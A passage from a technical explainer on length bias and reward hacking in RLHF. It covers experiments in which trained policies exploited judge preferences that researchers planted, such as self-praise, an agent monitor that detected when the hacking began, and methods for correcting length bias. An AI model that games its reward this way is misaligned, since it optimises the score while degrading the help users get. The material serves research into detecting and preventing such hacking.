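| Health | Particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |
| Health | A set output format | No hacking seen | – |

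Before training, the model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. All three hacked policies trained on instructions finished below the starting IFBench score. Of the three trained on health, only the self-praise policy finished below the starting HealthBench score. The other two improved, but by much less than the policy trained without a planted bonus.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the two unexploited preferences were too rare in those tasks for the policy to find in time. The policy tended to exploit the other six sooner when the feature was already as common in good answers as in poor ones. Self-praise was more common in poor answers early in training, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it. If this pattern extends to length, a policy should find a length bonus early, because longer answers to open questions are often better.

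Damage from a planted flaw didn't always show up when another judge evaluated the policy. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs, the self-praise policy trained on instructions scored higher (10.5) than the policy trained without a bonus (8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge happened to favor some of what the policy had learned. This is only a possibility, because the self-praise policy trained on health questions did worse than its unbiased counterpart on the same benchmark.

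Because the clean score is part of the training reward, it isn't a held-out check. If the ordinary judge has a length bias, longer answers raise the clean score even without a planted bonus. The benchmark scores are more independent evidence of lost quality.

Wang and colleagues also gave an agent the training logs, without the clean scores or the planted bonuses, and asked it to find when hacking began by comparing early answers with later ones. The best version detected hacking in all six cases, and its estimate of the starting step differed from the reference by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors, which examined training steps one at a time, missed three of the six cases. The agent ran on a Qwen model, as did the judges and the policy, so comparing answers over time revealed hacking even without a judge from another family.

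CHERRL didn't include a planted preference for length or a second judge meant to correct one, but it could be used to test how well such a judge works. Researchers could plant a known bonus for long answers, add a judge from another family to the reward, and measure how much of the growth in length disappears.

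## Removing the length bias from a single reward model

Correcting the reward model targets length directly, so it can remove a length bias that averaging in a second evaluator would leave in place if both evaluators shared it. In the running example, averaging in an unbiased evaluator only halved the growth in length. Subtracting the reward model's bias of 0.002 points per token stops the growth completely and increases the gain in true value from 0.028 points to 0.064. The correction also takes almost no compute, whereas a second evaluator has to score every answer. The main difficulty is estimating how much of the link between length and score is bias.

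### A fixed charge per token

The simplest correction is a length penalty:

corrected reward = r − αL

If α is too small, some of the bias remains, and if it is too large, the policy leaves out useful content. If α is set to the slope of a straight line fitted to the reward model's scores against length, it also includes any real link between length and quality. In the earlier case of a reward model with no length bias, where better answers tend to be longer (a correlation of 0.5), the fitted slope is 0.5 × 0.08 / 60, or about 0.00067 points per token. Subtracting this amount for each token stops desirable growth and reduces the quality gain from 0.064 to 0.048.

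The right value of the penalty coefficient α also changes during training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *ODIN* that removing the correlation between reward and length requires their covariance, which shifts as the policy's answers change. They instead used a constant α, tuned by hand. At a given length, this gave better answers than no penalty, but worse ones than the reward model they designed to replace the penalty.

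### Absorbing the bias and discarding it

Two early methods tried to separate length from quality while training the reward model. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained two networks together on the same preference pairs and multiplied their outputs to predict the human choice. The main network had 7 billion parameters. The other had 560 million and a higher learning rate, and random noise was added to its input to obscure the meaning of the words. It could therefore learn little beyond simple patterns such as length, which left the main network to learn the rest. During PPO, only the main network supplied the reward.

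On one of Shen and colleagues' two datasets, ordinary PPO lengthened a policy's answers from 513 to 689 (probably characters, since the limit was 512 tokens). With the new reward model, answers reached 586, so the method removed a little over half of the growth. A policy trained on the small network alone reached 684, which suggests that the small network had learned what drives length. Human annotators gave the new policy a win rate of 57.5% over ordinary PPO, with ties counted as half. But the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.18 to 0.15 for this model, and Shen and colleagues say their method may not eliminate the bias.

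ODIN, from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, uses one network with two linear output layers, or *heads*. One gives a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

- the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to r_Q + r_L
- |correlation of r_Q with length| − (correlation of r_L with length)
- the absolute dot product of the two heads' weights

The second term reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score correlates perfectly with it. The third term pushes the heads to use different features of the network. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both terms, so the method holds the size of each head's weights constant. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses r_Q as the reward.

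Chen and colleagues trained it on about 22,000 human comparisons. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. On pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, which is still worse than guessing. It may have stayed that low because the second term measures correlation across a batch of answers to different prompts. A score can be uncorrelated with length over the whole batch and still be higher for the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

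The researchers ran many training configurations and compared the best GPT-4 score at each average length, so that length would not distort the comparison between policies. Above 210 tokens, ODIN's policies always scored higher than the baselines, even those with length penalties, reward clipping and a larger tuning budget. Eight students who compared answers of similar average length also preferred ODIN's. ODIN also did better than an averaged ensemble in tests by Beigi and colleagues.

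Like the scoring layers that Ahmed and colleagues put on one network, ODIN's two heads share a network's features and mistakes, so they are not independent evaluators. The length head also has the opposite role to a second evaluator, because it collects the length bias and contributes nothing to the reward once the policy starts training. The small network of Shen and colleagues has the same role, although it is a separate model.

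### Fitting the shape of the bias

A per-token penalty assumes that each extra token inflates the reward by the same amount. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, instead learn the relationship between length and reward from data. They first train an ordinary reward model without correcting its bias. They then train a small network to predict that model's score from the answer's length alone. Finally, they train the reward model further on human preferences while penalising any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps, so the fitted curve is updated as the bias changes.

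The curve rose steeply and almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped. A constant per-token penalty would therefore be wrong for most answers. If the bias adds 0.002 points per token for the first 100 tokens and nothing afterwards, a penalty of 0.002 per token would take 0.6 points from a 300-token answer that gained only 0.2 from the bias.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns show the reward model's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer or the shorter answer. For the last two, the researchers used each reward model to relabel 8,000 pairs, then trained a policy on those pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the starting model's.

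| Reward model | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | Length-controlled win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 244 |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 62.2% | 174 |

The results for Gemma2-9B were similar. The fitted curve raised its win rate from 57.4% to 59.5% and shortened its answers from 267 tokens to 189. Overall accuracy hardly changed for either model. But Zhao and colleagues tested only DPO and best-of-8 selection, which exploit the reward model's remaining flaws much less than PPO or GRPO would.

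### Editing a finished reward model

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, leave the network alone and change only its last layer. Most reward models compute their score as w · h, where h is a list of numbers describing the answer and w is a list of weights. The method first learns to recognise seven attributes in h, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, partly from rewrites that lengthen or shorten an answer on purpose. For each attribute it finds the direction C in which h moves as the attribute increases, and changes the weights to

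w′ = w − λ · (w · C)/(C · C) · C

The score no longer depends on position along C when λ = 1, and half of the dependence remains when λ = 0.5. The edit also removes any useful information along C, so the researchers choose the λ that changes the scores most without reducing accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, the method uses the answers and their scores to pick which attributes to edit, without needing to know which answers people preferred.

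Combining several edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models on three bias benchmarks from 52.5% to 60.8%, from 32.8% to 50.8% and from 67.0% to 73.9%. The second benchmark consists of 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer even though the other was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting. On these pairs, the edits raised accuracy from well below chance to about chance. This benchmark can't detect overcorrection, because a model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%.

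The GRPO runs are a better test. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two policies on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model before and after editing the reward model. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the policies' responses from 1 to 10 and also rated their unnecessary verbosity.

| Policy and reward | Average words | Quality | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 274 | 4.24 | 0.53 |
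| Qwen3-4B, original reward model | 331 | 4.29 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited reward model | 285 | 4.53 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 301 | 3.85 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward model | 318 | 4.02 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited reward model | 291 | 4.01 | 0.55 |

For Qwen, the edit removed about four-fifths of the growth in answer length, and quality rose slightly. For Llama, answers ended up shorter than before training, and quality was the same as with the unedited reward. Sycophancy fell for both models. These runs used the reward model with the lowest initial score on the 1,000 pairs, so a less biased reward model might gain less from the same edit.

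### Scaling the reward instead of subtracting from it

Li and colleagues object to any penalty subtracted from the reward, because it gives the policy a way to earn reward without doing the task. If every answer in a group is wrong and scores 0, the shortest one has the highest reward after the subtraction, and GRPO reinforces it. In their tests, a subtracted penalty shortened answers quickly and reduced task performance at every strength they tried.

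Their method, GR³, multiplies instead:

reward = R / (1 + α · length / the group's mean length)

Wrong answers now stay at 0 whatever their length. If α is 0.5, a correct answer of average length keeps 67% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 50%. Each answer's length is compared with others in its group, so long answers to a hard question aren't penalized more when every attempt runs long.

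The next table compares methods for training a reasoning model on mathematics, with accuracy first and average tokens second. The method in the "correct answers only" row subtracts a penalty only when the answer is right.

| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0%, 12,885 | 87.2%, 5,788 |
| Limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5%, 3,419 | 86.5%, 1,438 |
| Limit of 8,000 tokens | 34.8%, 6,684 | 87.6%, 2,918 |
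| Penalty on correct answers only (weaker setting) | 41.4%, 9,544 | 76.0%, 1,349 |
| GR³ | 44.0%, 8,760 | 88.7%, 2,405 |

The fixed limits lowered accuracy on the hard competition problems, and the penalty on correct answers lowered it on the easier ones. GR³ shortened answers on both sets of problems without losing accuracy on either.

These rewards came from checking final answers, so no learned length bias was involved. Multiplying is harder to apply to a learned reward model because the analysis assumes rewards between 0 and 1, whereas a Bradley-Terry score can be negative. Shrinking a negative score towards zero raises a long answer's score. The scaling must also be strong enough to offset the length bias. In the earlier table of invented answers, the reward model gave 6 to a complete 120-word answer and 10 to the same answer padded to 400 words. If those two form a group, α = 0.5 turns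 the scores into 4.9 and 5.7, so the padded answer still scores higher. With α = 1 they become 4.1 and 3.9, and the shorter answer scores higher. Li and colleagues calibrate α so that the scaling doesn't make GRPO discourage typical high-quality answers. This protects good long answers but could also protect padded ones that the reward model overrates. Still, the 8-billion-parameter chat model described at the start, which reached a higher AlpacaEval score with less than half the tokens, was trained with this method.

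### When a correction shifts the problem

All of these methods judge success mainly by length and some overall measure of quality. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this can miss a failure they call *reward bias substitution*, in which removing one bias makes the policy exploit another more heavily. Their main experiment is the length-penalised GRPO training mentioned earlier. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward, with four runs of 600 steps at each setting. Between no penalty and the strongest one:

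- average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens
- average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84
- accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%
- the ability of stated confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.72 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. A loss of 15 percentage points is large for a 17% reduction in answer length. But the size of the penalty was a fixed choice rather than an estimate of the reward model's length bias, so the stronger settings may have subtracted more reward than the bias had added. The results show that a length penalty can cause this damage, but not whether an exact correction would have caused as much.

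Substitution needs the unwanted features to be correlated with each other. The simple model from earlier shows why. Suppose the reward model also adds 0.05 points for each standard deviation of confident tone, and that confident answers tend to be shorter because hedging takes words. Let the correlation between confidence and length be −0.4, which makes their covariance −24. Training shifts confidence by its covariance with the reward, divided by β:

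(0.002 × (−24) + 0.05) / 0.1 = 0.02 standard deviations

The two biases almost cancel because hedges add length, which the reward model also prefers. Removing the length bias leaves a shift toward confidence of 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 standard deviations. If the penalty overshoots and leaves a length slope of −0.002, the shift is 0.98 standard deviations. If length and confidence were uncorrelated, the correction wouldn't affect confidence in this model. If length were positively correlated with another exploited feature, as it might be with the use of lists, removing the length bias would reduce that exploit too.

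Removing the length bias can also amplify the reward model's other flaws through GRPO's normalisation, even if those flaws are uncorrelated with length. In the running example, removing the bias shrinks the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.144 to 0.08. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so everything left in the reward counts 1.8 times as much.

Correlated features don't always lead to substitution. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for model and prompt. A length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy in the GRPO runs, although this correlation might have led it to encourage sycophancy.

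A developer can't rule out substitution by testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove this with four cases that share the same reward model, correction and test data but have different starting policies. Any score computed on the test data is the same in all four, yet training succeeds in one case, succeeds with a side effect in another, shifts the bias in a third and overcorrects in the fourth. To tell the cases apart, a developer needs answers from policies optimised with and without the correction, and measurements of other features as well as length. The researchers surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that reported all of this.

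They also retested two published corrections on five reward models with best-of-n selection. One, by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled answers to all prompts. But among answers to the *same* prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers. The length-controlled win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points for one. The other correction, which removes a direction from the reward model much as BiasReducer does, still improved results for four of the five.

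One curve fitted across all prompts can't separate the length a question requires from the length a policy adds if some questions need 50 words and others 500. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that users often want detail and sometimes ask for it outright, so a correlation of zero may be the wrong target. Bu and colleagues (2025) responded to this problem with a correction that adjusts to each prompt. Lamparth and colleagues list this correction and Huang and colleagues' method among five under which true quality fell in at least one setting. This evidence suggests that length corrections sometimes lower quality, and a mismatch with the prompt is one of several plausible causes.

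### Does a second evaluator have the same problem?

Lamparth and colleagues state their argument for any reward that is a single number, so it also covers two evaluators' scores combined into one. If the second evaluator measures only length, adding its score is the same as adding a length penalty, and the whole argument applies. In *LongWriter-Zero*, for example, the policy met its length target by repeating earlier passages in slightly different words.

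By contrast, an evaluator that judges quality dilutes many of the first evaluator's biases at once. The next table extends the example of length and confidence, with a quality gain of 0.064 points in every row.

| Training reward | Change in length (tokens) | Change in confidence (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | +60 | +0.02 |
| Reward model with its length bias removed | −12 | +0.50 |
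| Average with an evaluator that has neither bias | +30 | +0.01 |
| Average with an evaluator that shares only the confidence bias | +24 | +0.26 |
| Length bias removed, then averaged with an evaluator that has neither bias | −6 | +0.25 |

Averaging with an evaluator that has neither bias halves both, so they still cancel and confidence barely changes, but half of the growth in length remains. If the second evaluator also favors confident answers, averaging weakens only the length bias, and the policy becomes more confident, as it would after a partial length correction. So a second evaluator can also cause substitution, with the policy shifting from exploiting the biases that evaluator lacks to exploiting the ones it shares. These numbers are invented, and the GRPO and best-of-n experiments above used one reward model at a time, so neither the example nor the experiments show how often this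 happens in practice.

The last row of the table combines the two remedies. Adding the second evaluator to the correction halves the rise in confidence, and adding the correction to averaging stops the growth in length. A correction can remove a bias that every evaluator shares if the developer can identify and measure it, while a second evaluator can dilute errors that nobody has identified. Meituan's reward for writing tasks already combines the two remedies, using a reward model, a rubric and a length score.

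The order of the steps matters because correcting one evaluator's length bias may still leave the combined score biased. Suppose a developer removes the reward model's length bias completely and then averages in a harmlessness model with a slope of −0.002. The average slope is −0.001, and in the original example answers become 36 tokens shorter than they should be. The developer can avoid this error by measuring and correcting the slope of the combined score. The slope needs to be measured among answers to the same prompt, and again during the run as the policy's answers change.
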